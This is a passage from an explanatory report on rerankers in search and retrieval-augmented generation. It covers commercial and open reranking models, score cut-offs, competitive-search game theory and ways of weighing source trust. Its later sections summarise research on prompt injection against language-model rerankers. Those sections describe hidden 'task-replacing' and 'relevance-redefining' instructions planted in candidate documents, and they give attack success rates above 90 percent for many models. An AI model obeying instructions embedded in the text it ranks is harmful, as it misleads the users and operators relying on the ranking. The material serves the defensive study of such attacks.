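They can, however, adjust the reranker's order. An Azure scoring profile is a set of rules that raises some documents, such as recent ones. These rules used to affect only the first stage, and the reranker then overrode them. In a 2025 preview version, Microsoft made it possible to apply them again after reranking. In its example, the reranker gives one document 3.12 and another 2.98. The rules raise these scores to 5.61 and 7.68, so the second document finishes first. A shop could use this to favour sellers with few returns, since the text of a listing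 can't directly change the number of returns.

Developers using Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications, can call a reranker on its own or through Knowledge Bases, a managed document search. AWS says the reranker's order overrides the default ranking in Knowledge Bases. Developers can choose which metadata fields the reranker considers, according to AWS's *VectorSearchBedrockRerankingConfiguration*. As with Cohere's labelled text, how useful a field is as evidence depends on who filled it in.

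Google Cloud's *Improve search and RAG quality with ranking API* describes a paid ranking service that needs little more than the query and each record's title, content or both. Google's vector search service can also merge several result lists and send 1 to 1,000 candidates to the ranker. Google Cloud's *Reranking search results with VertexRanker* describes templates that let the operator choose how to build each record's title from the stored fields.

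Databases are also adding reranking. MongoDB's *Now in Public Preview* (2026) introduced a single command that runs rerank-2.5 inside its Atlas database. MongoDB reports average accuracy gains of 23.84 percent over keyword search and 10.82 percent over vector search. *Reranking*, from the search database turbopuffer, describes a similar step that doesn't require a separate account with a reranking company. Egan (2026), in *Improve search relevance with semantic reranking and BM25 score projection*, announced the general release of semantic reranking for Microsoft's Cosmos DB on 17 November.

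These services make it easy to add a reranker to a collection that wasn't designed for one. A developer may add one line to a query over customer reviews without considering that a language model will now read every review as a possible answer.

### Open models and general chat models

A company that runs its own reranker can choose from many models with downloadable weights. Alibaba released Qwen3-Reranker in 2025 in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It takes an instruction along with the query and document, and gives a yes-or-no judgment of whether the document satisfies both the query and the instruction. The widely used bge-reranker-v2-m3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's BGE family, takes only a query and a passage, so its ranking criterion is fixed.

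Jina AI's jina-reranker-v3, also from 2025, reads up to 64 documents in one input so it can compare them. It returns one score per document, but each score depends on the other documents in the input. The same is true of Jev when passages share a request.

Some newer rerankers read images too. Oldridge (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank*, describes a reranker from the chipmaker Nvidia that scores one candidate at a time and accepts text, images or both. In a shop's search results, such a reranker could detect that a bottle described as plastic in the title is steel in the photograph. But the seller usually supplies the photograph as well as the title, so the photograph isn't independent evidence.

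A general chat model needs only a prompt to work as a reranker. In AlloyDB, a Google database, developers can rank search results with either a dedicated ranking model or a general language model, according to Google Cloud's *Rank search results*. A general model gives the operator the most freedom, since the operator can tell it to prefer primary sources, ignore promotional language or explain its choice. The operator also has to write the prompt, mark where each document begins and ends, and handle unusable output.

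The supplier of an open model or chat model often knows nothing about the documents it will rank. One company may use Qwen3-Reranker for staff manuals and another for anonymous forum posts, and only the operator can tell which kind of text the model is ranking.

### What operators do with the score

The simplest use of a reranker's scores is to sort the results, but one result always comes first, even if none is relevant. In an example from Voyage AI, the question is when Apple will hold its conference call, and only one of six short passages contains the answer. That passage scores 0.94, followed by one about twentieth-century electronics at 0.29 and one about photosynthesis at 0.26. A system that passes the top three to a generator would include both irrelevant passages.

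An operator can avoid this by setting a cut-off. Cohere suggests collecting 30 to 50 typical queries, pairing each with a document that is only just relevant, and using the average score of these pairs as a starting point. Cohere also warns that scores may not be proportional to relevance, so a document that scores 0.91 is not necessarily twice as relevant as one that scores much lower.

Cohere describes Rerank 5's scores as consistent enough across queries and subjects for one cut-off to work everywhere. In *Cohere 推出 Rerank 5 重排模型*, a report on a Chinese news site, 李 (2026) writes that the score roughly represents the probability that a document is useful, and gives recommended cut-offs of about 0.5 for Pro and 0.45 for Fast. But Cohere's best-practice guide still describes scores as dependent on the query and doesn't exempt Rerank 5, so an operator would be wise to test the cut-off on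 its own documents first.

Even a carefully chosen cut-off can stop working when the model changes. Pinecone announced that, from 1 August 2026, it would automatically send requests for Cohere's Rerank 3.5 to Rerank 4 Fast. The two models score differently, so Pinecone advised customers to set their cut-offs again before the switch. Microsoft warns that Azure's scores can shift slightly with the infrastructure or a model update, and advises customers not to make their cut-offs too precise.

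A cut-off makes the score itself worth manipulating. If a system shows only the order, a higher score helps the storage box from the earlier example only if it moves the box above another product. If the generator receives everything above 0.5, a rise from 0.48 to 0.52 is enough to include the box in what the generator receives, even if its rank stays the same.

Rerank 5 can also score each relevant passage within a document, a feature called Context Focus. The operator can then pass only the highest-scoring passages to the generator. This saves tokens, but the generator may receive a claim without a warning that appears two paragraphs later. Cohere recommends the feature for specific questions and advises using the full document for broad tasks such as summaries.

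Finally, a system can use the scores to choose its next step. Cohere suggests that if no document scores above the cut-off, the system could search again or answer "I don't know".

### What the antitrust case revealed about Google

Google's main search engine ranks pages that anyone can write. Testifying in the US government's antitrust case against Google in October 2023, Pandu Nayak, a company vice president responsible for search, said that methods requiring less computation first narrow the web to a few hundred pages. RankBrain, a machine-learned model, then adjusts the scores of only the top 20 or 30 because it requires more computation. DeepRank, another model used after the initial narrowing, uses BERT, the language model that Nogueira and Cho turned into a reranker.

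Google combines these models with evidence that a page's author doesn't write. A system called Navboost uses 13 months of data about which results people clicked. Nayak also told the court that handing the whole ranking over to deep-learning systems would be risky because the ranking would become hard to control. This testimony is from 2023, and Google may well have changed the models and the balance between them since.

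Google's Gemini models can use a search called FastSearch to find web pages that support their answers, according to Judge Amit Mehta's September 2025 ruling on remedies. FastSearch relies on RankEmbed, a set of ranking signals that Google developed from search logs and human evaluators' ratings. It is faster than ordinary Google Search but retrieves fewer documents, and the ruling describes its results as lower in quality. The list an AI model reads may therefore have gone through less ranking than the one a person sees.

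### Shops and platforms that teach a smaller model

Large shops rarely have time to run a big language model on every search, so some distil its judgments into a smaller model beforehand. Shang, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe such a system at Walmart in *Knowledge Distillation for Enhancing Walmart E-commerce Search Relevance Using Large Language Models*. They trained a large model to judge how well a product matched a query, then used it to label many more pairs of queries and products. A smaller model learned from these labels how far apart two products should score. With enough of this extra data, the smaller model outperformed the large one, and Walmart put it into its live search. The reranker in *ZooWork-ShopRanker* uses the same general approach.

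In a marketplace, sellers write much of the text that rerankers read. A smaller model trained on a larger one's labels may also learn its mistakes. If the larger model consistently overrates listings described as "premium", its thousands of labels will train the smaller model to do the same. But shops rarely rank products by relevance score alone. They can also use purchases, price, stock and delivery times, most of which a seller can't change by writing a better description.

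On the image-sharing platform Pinterest, the text a ranker reads about a single image can come from several people. Wang, Sundararaman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Pinterest Search Relevance Using Large Language Models*, trained a large model on human relevance labels, used it to label more data and distilled it into a model fast enough for live searches. For each image, the model reads the title and description, the names of the boards where users have saved it, and past searches that led people to engage with it. It also reads a caption that another AI model generated from the image.

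Someone who posts a picture of a storage box can call it a water bottle in the title. They would have a harder time getting strangers to save it to boards about water bottles, and the automatic caption will probably mention a box. An ordinary text reranker can use the title, boards and caption if the operator collects them and keeps each source separate.

### Agents that search more than once

A research agent searches, reads some of the results and decides whether to search again. Reranking helps limit how much it reads. Oldridge reports that adding a reranker improved retrieval accuracy and reduced an agent's token use. 李 reports that in tests of Rerank 5 with a search agent, the full system used up to 41 percent fewer tokens than one with BM25, and accuracy rose from 39 to 52 percent. These tests measured the whole system, so the reranker may not account for all of the improvement.

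In Azure's agentic retrieval, a language model reads the conversation and splits the question into smaller queries. The service runs these at the same time, reranks the results of each and merges the best. In Microsoft's cost example, one question leads to three queries, and the reranker reads 50 passages of 500 tokens for each, for a total of 150 passages, or 75,000 tokens. At the example's prices, planning and reranking together cost about a fifth of a cent.

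Where the agent searches determines who can write the candidate documents. On the open web, anyone can, and a page has several chances to appear if the agent runs several queries. A reranker added after the search engine may also have less information about a page than the engine does, because the engine can use clicks and links but may return only a title, an address and some text.

Rank affects what the agent reads in the first round, which can influence what it searches for in the second. If the agent treats a high score as a sign that it has found enough, a page that looks like a complete answer could end the search before the agent finds a better source.

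### What suppliers tell customers about untrusted text

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes defences for language models in business software generally. These include stricter system prompts, a technique called Spotlighting that separates untrusted text from the rest of the input, and tools that detect attacks. The article doesn't discuss the semantic ranker.

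Microsoft's transparency note for Azure AI Search, updated in February 2026, concentrates on accuracy. Microsoft advises customers to trust answers extracted by the semantic ranker only if they are confident that the indexed information is correct, to test the system, and to check that their data suits the purpose. It also advises particular care in areas such as recruitment because of possible bias, not because applicants write the documents. Neither the note nor Microsoft's overviews of semantic ranking and agentic retrieval mention prompt injection or planted documents.

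Cohere's model page and best-practice guide, Voyage AI's documentation and MongoDB's announcement of rerank-2.5 do not mention them either. The limitations Cohere lists for Rerank 5 concern images, instructions and Context Focus. Microsoft's catalogue entry for an older Cohere model, *Cohere rerank v3 english*, has headings for safety techniques, safety evaluations and known limitations, but under each Microsoft notes that the provider has not supplied the information.

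A reranker may resist manipulation even if its developer guide describes no defenses, because the supplier may train the model on misleading documents or filter its input without saying so there. But the evaluation that Microsoft describes for its semantic ranker compares rankings with relevance labels, and a high score on such a test would not show how the ranker handles a document written to deceive it. A marketplace with thousands of competing sellers needs that information, while a company searching its staff manuals may not, yet the suppliers' guides offer both the same advice.

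## Four views on how far a reranker should trust a document

When a shop reranks its sellers' listings with a language model, it trusts those listings in several ways at once. Ordinary reranking makes five assumptions:

1. A candidate is material to judge, and the model will not take it as a command.
2. Text that looks relevant is relevant.
3. A relevant document is probably also useful and true.
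4. The model reads what a person would see on the page.
5. Earlier stages have already removed the bad documents.

Any of these assumptions could fail for the storage box listing in the earlier example. The listing could contain an instruction to the model, or describe the box in the words shoppers use to search for a bottle. A seller whose product does match the query could make a false claim about it. The shop's index may include text that its pages don't show shoppers, and the shop may not check listings before they reach the reranker. All five assumptions usually hold for a staff handbook, so a reranker that works well there can fail in a marketplace with the same settings.

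### The probability ranking principle

Most ranking methods rest on the probability ranking principle, which is that a search system should order documents by the probability that each is relevant to the person searching. Suppose three product listings have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. A shopper who opens the first two will find 1.5 relevant listings on average, compared with at most 1.1 for any other pair.

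In *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, Robertson (1977) showed that the principle holds under certain assumptions and fails without them. He thought its main difficulty was that it ranks each document independently of the rest. If two listings are near-copies, the second adds little once the shopper has read the first, but the principle still ranks both highly.

A search system can rank documents by how relevant they are as well as by how likely they are to be relevant. One document may be certain to answer half the question, while another has an even chance of answering all of it. In *Ranking in Principle*, Robertson and Belkin (1978) concluded that neither the degree of relevance nor its probability is adequate alone, and that no single principle can replace the two. Among rerankers, monoT5 scores documents by probability, while Azure's semantic ranker scores them by degree.

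The principle does not limit a system to the candidate's own words. Robertson expected the system to estimate relevance from all the information available to it, which could include who published a page. Rerankers tend to judge the text alone because of how researchers build and test them. A cross-encoder takes a query and a passage as input, and the labels in a collection such as MS MARCO record whether a passage is relevant, not whether it is true.

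The people who wrote the documents in test collections were not competing in the test. Many older collections consist of newspaper articles or scientific abstracts. MS MARCO's passages come from web pages, and some publishers surely wanted a high rank in Bing, but none could rewrite a page after seeing how a new reranker had placed it. In *Competitive Search*, Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022) argue that a fixed snapshot like this can't properly test a ranking method for the web because it leaves out publishers' responses.

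BM25 counts words and cannot carry out instructions, so for decades nobody had to defend the assumption that a candidate document is never a command. The assumption became doubtful only when search systems began to rank with models that follow written instructions.

### How web search learned to distrust pages

Search engines for the open web gave up most of these assumptions early, because publishers compete for rank. When engines mainly counted words, publishers repeated likely query words in their pages, a practice called keyword stuffing. One response was to use evidence from other people's pages. PageRank, the link-based score on which Google built its early search engine, gives a page p the score

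PR(p) = (1 − d) / N + d × sum over pages q that link to p of PR(q) / L(q)

where N is the number of pages, L(q) is the number of links on page q, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A page with ten links therefore passes 8.5 percent of its own score to each page it links to. A publisher can't get a link from a national newspaper by editing its own site.

But publishers created or bought other links. *RLRF* (2025), which trains language models to compete for rank, describes how publishers' methods changed with the rankers, from keyword stuffing against word counting to attempts to manipulate PageRank, and now to content written with language models. *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* (2018) reports that much of the research on adversarial search had gone into identifying spam in pages and links.

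Spam filters handle only part of the problem. Kurland and Tennenholtz distinguish illegitimate "black hat" methods, such as spam, from legitimate "white hat" ones, such as rewording a page to match what people search for. Adding a few query words can raise a page's score without making the page worse or turning it into spam, so a spam classifier should not remove it. Kurland and Tennenholtz suggest changing BM25's underlying model to allow for words that a publisher added to improve a page's rank, but it is difficult to estimate how many words those are.

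A company that builds its own index for retrieval-augmented generation often has no link scores, click data or spam classifier. If it adds outside documents, its reranker may have to work without the protections that web search developed over many years.

### When publishers react to the ranking

Tennenholtz and Kurland point out in *Rethinking Search Engines and Recommendation Systems* (2019) that the makers of ranked items often have a stake in the ranking and respond to it. Their responses can undermine the probability ranking principle even if the system judges relevance perfectly and no publisher lies, as Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland proved with a simple model in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (2017).

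Suppose two websites write about reusable bottles. Of every 1,000 searches, 700 are about how to clean a bottle and 300 are about how to recycle one. Each site has one page, which can cover cleaning, recycling or both. Readers open only the first result. A page devoted to their question is worth 1 to them, and a page that covers both is worth 0.9, because they have to find the right part. Each publisher earns what its readers gain. If the two pages are equally relevant, each comes first half the time.

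The table compares strict relevance ranking with a method that sometimes departs from it. In searches about cleaning, when one page covers only cleaning and another also covers the other topic, the second method ranks the broader page first about 32 percent of the time.

| The two pages | Earnings under strict relevance ranking | Earnings with occasional swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Both on cleaning | 350 + 350 = 700 | 350 + 350 = 700 |
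| One on cleaning, one on both topics | 700 + 270 = 970 | 473.7 + 473.7 = 947.4 |
| One on cleaning, one on recycling | 700 + 300 = 1,000 | 700 + 300 = 1,000 |

Under strict ranking, the publisher of the recycling page earns 300 but could earn 350 by writing about cleaning instead. A publisher who covers both topics earns only 270 and has even more reason to switch. Both publishers end up writing about cleaning, so the 300 people who ask about recycling find nothing. Neither publisher can then gain by changing alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

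With the swaps, a publisher who covers both topics earns 473.7, so a publisher no longer gains by duplicating the other site's page. The publishers can settle on one page about cleaning and one about both topics. In a less favourable equilibrium, each publisher chooses at random between those two kinds of page, but readers still get about 908 in total, well above 700.

For any fixed pair of pages, strict ranking is at least as good as ranking with the swaps. It would give readers 970 from the narrow and broad pages, compared with 947 with the swaps, but the broad page doesn't last under strict ranking.

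Strict relevance ranking is still optimal in this model if every page covers a single topic and all publishers write equally well, or if readers get little from broad pages. If publishers differ in quality, strict ranking can leave readers with as little as half of the best possible total. For two publishers, Ben Basat and colleagues guarantee about 59 percent of that total by tossing a coin between the two pages whenever the weaker one is at least 68 percent as good as the stronger.

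A larger limit for the question of trust is that each publisher in the model earns exactly what its readers gain, whereas someone who plants a misleading document gains when readers lose. The theorem therefore shows that a ranking can damage a collection without any dishonesty, but it does not cover how much harm a dishonest publisher could do.

Real publishers also don't know the ranking formula, and their best clue to it is the page that currently ranks first. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) describes copying earlier winners as an equilibrium strategy when the formula is secret. Kurland and Tennenholtz warn that if the winning page contains false claims, copying may spread them. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues studied this kind of contest between authors in *Information retrieval meets game theory* (2017), and controlled competitions showed that it made content less diverse.

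Later theorists look for ranking methods under which publishers eventually stop rewriting. In *The Search for Stability*, Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023) considered publishers who want to rank first without straying far from their original documents. Under the probability ranking principle, these publishers often fail to reach a stable state, which harms users in the long run. Madmon and colleagues propose alternatives, which can involve a trade-off between publishers' and users' gains. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) extends the analysis to rankings that reward variety, and assumes that publishers know exactly how the ranker works.

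Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated such a contest with a language model as the ranker. They used 20 queries in each of six domains, including retail and news, with five to ten documents per query. In each round, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents, and a statistical model picked the five features, out of 25, that best separated the top tenth from the rest. GPT-5.4-mini then rewrote about 29 percent of the losing documents to resemble the winners in those features. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged quality.

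After 20 rounds, the correlation between a document's resemblance to the winners and its quality had fallen in all six domains, by 0.068 on average. For web questions it fell from 0.202 to 0.095. Gao and colleagues repeated the simulation in three domains with randomly chosen features, and the correlation fell much less or not at all. The documents did not generally get worse, and in retail they improved. The correlations were also weak from the start. The simulation therefore supports the fairly narrow point that the features a ranker rewards become a poorer guide to quality once enough authors write for it.

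### Judge relevance and leave trust to the index

One answer is that a reranker should rank documents only by semantic relevance, as Cohere's Rerank 5 does. Cohere doesn't present this as a position on trust, but the design suits people who want to keep relevance and trust separate.

They have a good case, because a document's text is poor evidence of where it came from, while an index can record who uploaded the document, who approved it and who may read it. A rule that admits only approved documents gives the same result every time, and an auditor can check it. Access control in particular has to come before ranking. If an employee isn't allowed to read a salary file, the file should never reach the reranker, because a low score can't guarantee that it stays out of the answer.

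People also need different things from the same collection. A patient looking for treatment advice should get reliable pages, but a researcher who studies health myths wants the myths at the top. A reranker that judges only relevance can serve both if each operator chooses a suitable set of documents.

Some evidence suggests that rerankers would judge sources badly from text anyway. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *AuthorityBench*, asked five language models to judge the authority of websites and compared the answers with PageRank scores. When Qwen3-32B scored lists of ten websites from their domain names alone, its scores correlated with PageRank at 0.74. Adding text from each site lowered the correlation to 0.63. Yao and colleagues suggest that the models attended to surface features of the writing. But when the models compared two sites of similar authority, the text often helped.

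This division of work depends on somebody vetting the documents. The owner of a staff handbook can do that, but nobody can approve every page on the open web, and a shop with millions of listings can check only some of them closely. Asking a model to judge only relevance also doesn't ensure that it will, because a seller's text may still affect how the model does the task.

### Count the reranker as a defence

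Other researchers expect bad documents to reach the reranker and think it will stop many of them. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this protection a "free lunch" in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*. Operators add rerankers to improve search results and often train them on harmless documents from their own field. According to Yang and colleagues, such a reranker also filters out many planted documents without being trained to recognise them.

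Their explanation starts with how differently the two stages process text. A vector retriever can select a passage because it covers the right subject or repeats the question. A cross-encoder can detect that an inserted question doesn't fit the text around it. A writer who wants a passage to reach the generator must therefore make it score well with both models, and text tailored to one may score badly with the other.

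The short list of candidates is also an advantage. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that it is practical for a reranker to compare candidates with one another. Fifty candidates make 1,225 pairs, whereas a million documents make about 500 billion. One system in the survey, GRADA, builds a graph of the similarities between retrieved documents and uses it to rank planted ones lower.

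Using a reranker as a defence is appealing in practice because many systems already have one. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) is mainly about an attack, but it recommends reranking as a layer of defence and puts the extra delay at 100 to 200 milliseconds.

Nobody in this group claims that a reranker is enough, and Yang and colleagues make this clear in their title. They also add the target question to every candidate before reranking. This removes the advantage a planted document gains by repeating the question, so the reranker alone may not explain their results. The explanation also works best for clumsy documents. A fluent page that gives a false answer contains no misplaced question to detect, and it may look more relevant than a page that gives an honest but hedged answer.

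### Treat the ranker as a way in for attackers

Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Ranking Blind Spot* that the reranker itself is the weak point. They study general language models prompted to rank documents, and describe two failures. In boundary confusion, the model fails to separate a document's text from the instructions it should follow. In priority confusion, it drops its original ranking criteria when a document supplies conflicting ones.

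These failures are hard to remove because they come from the model's ability to follow written instructions, which also lets a chat model rank documents without special training. The operator's request and the seller's listing reach the model as one stream of text, so it has to work out from their meaning which instructions to follow. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases will miss the same request worded differently.

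A word-based ranker doesn't have this problem, so people who take the risk seriously may reasonably ask whether the better rankings are worth it.

Qian and colleagues call for changes to the architecture instead of simple patches. Their main example is a separate, privileged channel for trusted prompts, so the model would not have to recognise the operator's instructions by their wording. They also suggest training models on examples of attacks and detecting text that tries to manipulate the ranker. Those two proposals seem closer to patches, since both depend on future attacks resembling known ones.

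The disagreement with researchers who rely on the reranker as a filter is smaller than it looks, because the two sides studied different kinds of models. Yang and colleagues used MiniLM and ELECTRA, small models trained to output a relevance score. Qian and colleagues used general models such as GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, which write an answer to a prompt. A scoring model has no written task for a document to replace, although a document can still receive a higher score than it deserves. It's quite possible that one kind of reranker reduces the risk and the other adds to it. Models trained for ranking that also accept instructions, such as Qwen3-Reranker and rerank-2.5, fall between the two.

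### Weigh reliability along with relevance

In health search, a page with the wrong answer can be as relevant as a page with the right one. TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations that the US standards institute NIST organises, had a track on this problem. Participants built systems to promote credible and correct information over incorrect information. Each topic concerned a health problem and a treatment, such as putting ice on a burn.

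The track treated incorrect documents as harmful, whereas an ordinary test would treat them as irrelevant at worst. According to NIST's *Proceedings* for 2021, the organisers compared each system's results with two orderings, one of helpful documents and one of harmful ones, which took account of usefulness, correctness and credibility. The best systems' results were close to the helpful ordering and far from the harmful one. A high nDCG based only on relevance labels would not show whether a system had achieved this.

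Yao and colleagues see judging credibility as the next step in how researchers use language models to assess documents. Researchers first had the models judge whether a document was on topic. They then noticed that an on-topic document could lack the needed fact, and began to ask whether it was useful for answering the question. Judging credibility means also asking whether the source can be trusted. For example, a fluently written lifestyle blog may say that drinking water with meals harms digestion, while the Mayo Clinic may say it doesn't. Both pages are on topic, and a generator could use either in its answer.

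Yao and colleagues tested whether the source matters by collecting 120 yes-or-no questions, each with ten web pages. Language models chose one, three or five pages by relevance, usefulness or the authority of the source, then answered from those pages. When choosing by authority, the models saw only the web addresses. Choosing by authority gave the most accurate answers for all five models, whatever the number of pages. With five pages, Qwen3-14B was 73 percent accurate when it chose by authority, 67 percent by usefulness and 45 percent by relevance. With all ten pages, it was 58 percent accurate.

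For four of the five models, choosing by relevance was worse than not choosing at all. But the test favoured authority, because Yao and colleagues picked subjects that attract misinformation and deliberately mixed sources with high and low PageRank. Relevance would probably matter more on questions such as the capacity of a bottle.

Combining reliability with relevance can be very simple. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use

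score = similarity to the query × reliability of the source type

with 0.90 for government sources, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A blog post with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.40, so a government page with a similarity of 0.60 overtakes it at 0.54. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon set these values by hand and acknowledge that they may not be the best ones. Choosing them means deciding how much relevance to give up for a more reliable source, and the right exchange rate for medical advice is unlikely to suit restaurant reviews.

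Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also acknowledge that an attacker could defeat the method by labeling a misleading document as highly reliable. The label, like the metadata fields that hosted rerankers use, is useful only if the document's writer can't edit it. People who leave trust to the index would agree, but they would use the label in a rule that either admits a document or excludes it, whereas a reliability weight lets a doubtful source through if it's relevant enough.

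Authority signals can also mislead. Yao and colleagues note that new sources gain PageRank slowly, and that a respected specialist blog may score below a general news aggregator. In a shop's search, a weight based on past sales and ratings would disadvantage an honest new seller. Once a signal affects rank, publishers have a reason to manipulate it, as they did with links.

### Where the views part

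An operator could combine parts of all four views. A shop might vet its sellers, rerank with a small scoring model, avoid using general chat models on untrusted listings and give some weight to return rates. Which of these measures it should rely on most depends on five factual questions.

If rerankers often follow instructions inside the documents they rank, telling a model to judge only relevance offers little protection, because a document can change what the model is judging. If only certain kinds of model do this, or only in certain ranking formats, an operator may be able to avoid the problem by choosing a different model or format.

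Giving planted documents directly to a reranker does not show whether they would get through a full pipeline, because the retriever might never have found them. Tests that use only a retriever and a generator leave out the reranker, which might have removed the planted documents. To support the view that a reranker works as a filter, researchers need end-to-end tests, preferably with documents whose writers knew that there would be a reranker.

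The third question is whether a model can distinguish relevance from a good imitation of it. Any reranker that scores text relies to some extent on being able to do so. If it can't, the evidence has to come from outside the text, and operators need either a well-guarded index or reliability signals. The distinction isn't always clear even to people. For example, a seller who rewrites an accurate listing to match common searches may be helping shoppers find it.

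Laboratory attacks can show that a weakness exists, but not whether anyone exploits it in live search systems, or how often such attempts succeed against systems with link data, click data and spam filters. An operator needs to know both to decide how much to spend on defences.

Finally, can operators fix the problem without making search unacceptably worse? A defence might lower the quality of ordinary rankings, slow down every search or push down legitimate documents that resemble planted ones. It might also stop working once attackers learn how it works. If most defences for existing models have such drawbacks, the case for a different architecture becomes much stronger.

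## Do rerankers obey instructions hidden in candidates?

Most of the general language models that researchers have tested as rerankers obey instructions hidden in candidates, often in more than nine trials out of ten. But these tests mainly used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models resist such instructions much better in related tasks such as grading essays. There seem to be no published tests of the dedicated rerankers that companies rent.

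### Two kinds of hidden instruction

Qian and colleagues wrote two kinds of instruction. Both refer to a marker, a distinctive piece of text that the attacker puts in the same document. A task-replacing instruction tells the model to stop judging relevance and report which document contains the marker. A relevance-redefining instruction leaves the ranking task in place but tells the model to treat the marked document as the most relevant, whatever its topic.

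An attacker who wants to replace the task needs to know the system's answer format, for example one of two letters. Redefining relevance works with any format, because the model still ranks in the usual way. Qian and colleagues therefore consider redefining relevance the more practical threat.

The researchers took queries and passages from TREC DL 2019 and 2020. In a pairwise trial, the model first chose between two passages that human judges had graded differently. The researchers then added the instruction to the passage the model had rejected and asked again. The attack succeeded if the model chose that passage. Setwise and listwise trials used four passages, and the attack succeeded if the altered passage became the model's pick in a setwise trial or came first in its list in a listwise trial. Each combination of model, format, instruction and test year had up to 4,096 trials, and trials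 with unusable output did not count.

If a model ignored the instruction, the success rate should be close to zero, since the altered passage had already lost once. The table gives the success rates, in percent, on the 2019 data with the instruction at the end of the passage.

| Model | Pairwise, task replaced | Pairwise, relevance redefined | Setwise, task replaced | Setwise, relevance redefined | Listwise, relevance redefined |
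|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.8 | 3.1 | 92.1 | 69.4 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4 | 26.8 | 71.6 | 61.7 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.3 | 98.2 | 91.3 | 96.9 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.4 | 95.1 | 92.1 | 96.7 | 97.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.0 | 91.6 | 95.6 | 91.2 | 96.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.6 | 71.0 | 97.7 | 91.4 | 97.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 99.95 | 97.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98.0 | 100 | 98.3 | 99.98 | 99.9 |

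When the instruction redefined relevance, GPT-4.1-mini switched to the altered passage in all 4,096 pairwise trials. Qwen3-8B did so in about 27 percent and Qwen3-1.7B in only 3 percent. But Qwen3-1.7B almost always obeyed the task-replacing instruction in the same format, so its 3 percent rate doesn't mean it can distinguish documents from commands. The results on the 2020 data were much the same.

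### The replication

In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to more models. The same group built the Amazon shopping pipeline described earlier.

In pairwise and setwise ranking, Yin and colleagues' success rates differed from the original ones by less than six percentage points on average. GPT-4.1-mini again switched its choice in every pairwise trial when the instruction redefined relevance. The small Qwen3 models were less consistent. Qwen3-8B obeyed that instruction in 8 percent of pairwise trials, compared with 27 percent originally, and in 84 percent of setwise trials, compared with 62 percent. Yin and colleagues used the original code but could not exactly match the hardware and software, so the figures for small models are probably only a rough guide.

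They also found that the task-replacing instruction Qian and colleagues used for listwise ranking contained an error that made models return unusable output, so the table above omits that combination. With a corrected instruction, success rates ranged from 22 percent for Qwen3-8B to 93 percent for Gemma-3-27B. Gemma's listwise figure in the table is also less certain because it rests on only 293 usable answers. The replication found a rate of 99.4 percent from 4,077 usable answers.

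The models were almost as easy to manipulate on medical papers, arguments, scientific claims and encyclopedia entries as on web passages. Across models, the average attack success rate on web passages had a correlation of 0.97 with the average rate on the other texts.

Document length may matter. The encyclopedia entries, which averaged 50 words, gave the highest success rates. Of two collections with similar relevance grades, the one with 292-word documents gave lower rates than the one with 161-word documents. Yin and colleagues suggest that a longer text dilutes the instruction. If so, an instruction hidden in a short product listing is more likely to work than one hidden in a long article. But the scientific claims collection, at 214 words, had lower rates than the 292-word one, which Yin and colleagues attribute to its cruder relevance labels. Four specialised collections are too few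 to separate the effect of length from that of the labels.

### The effect on a whole ranking

Yin and colleagues measured how much these attacks harm search results, which a successful attack on one choice doesn't show. They used BM25 to retrieve candidates for the 2019 queries, and 15 models each reranked the top 100 with setwise heapsort. They then added an instruction to every candidate that human judges had marked irrelevant, and had the models rerank again. They tested each model with both kinds of instruction, placed at the front or the back of the passage.

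The average nDCG@10 fell from 0.658 to 0.295. BM25 alone scored 0.506, so a shop under this attack would have done better without a reranker. The average understates the effect on a typical model because it includes two Flan-T5 models that were hardly affected and Gemma-3-1B, which ranked far worse than BM25 even without the attack. The average for the other 12 models fell from 0.691 to 0.235.

| Model | nDCG@10 without attack | Average under attack | Loss |
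|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.550 | 0.249 | 0.301 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.622 | 0.299 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.256 | 0.462 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.746 | 0.193 | 0.553 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.716 | 0.244 | 0.472 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.673 | 0.406 | 0.267 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.724 | 0.161 | 0.563 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.720 | 0.173 | 0.547 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.695 | 0.285 | 0.410 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.144 | 0.585 |
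| Flan-T5-Large (0.8B) | 0.660 | 0.670 | −0.010 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 0.695 | 0.700 | −0.005 |

These losses are so large partly because the test put an instruction in every irrelevant candidate and in none of the relevant ones. A model that obeyed perfectly would therefore rank all the irrelevant passages above all the relevant ones, which is worse than a random order. In a similar test by Qian and colleagues, Llama-3-70B fell from 0.698 to 0.019 on the 2020 queries.

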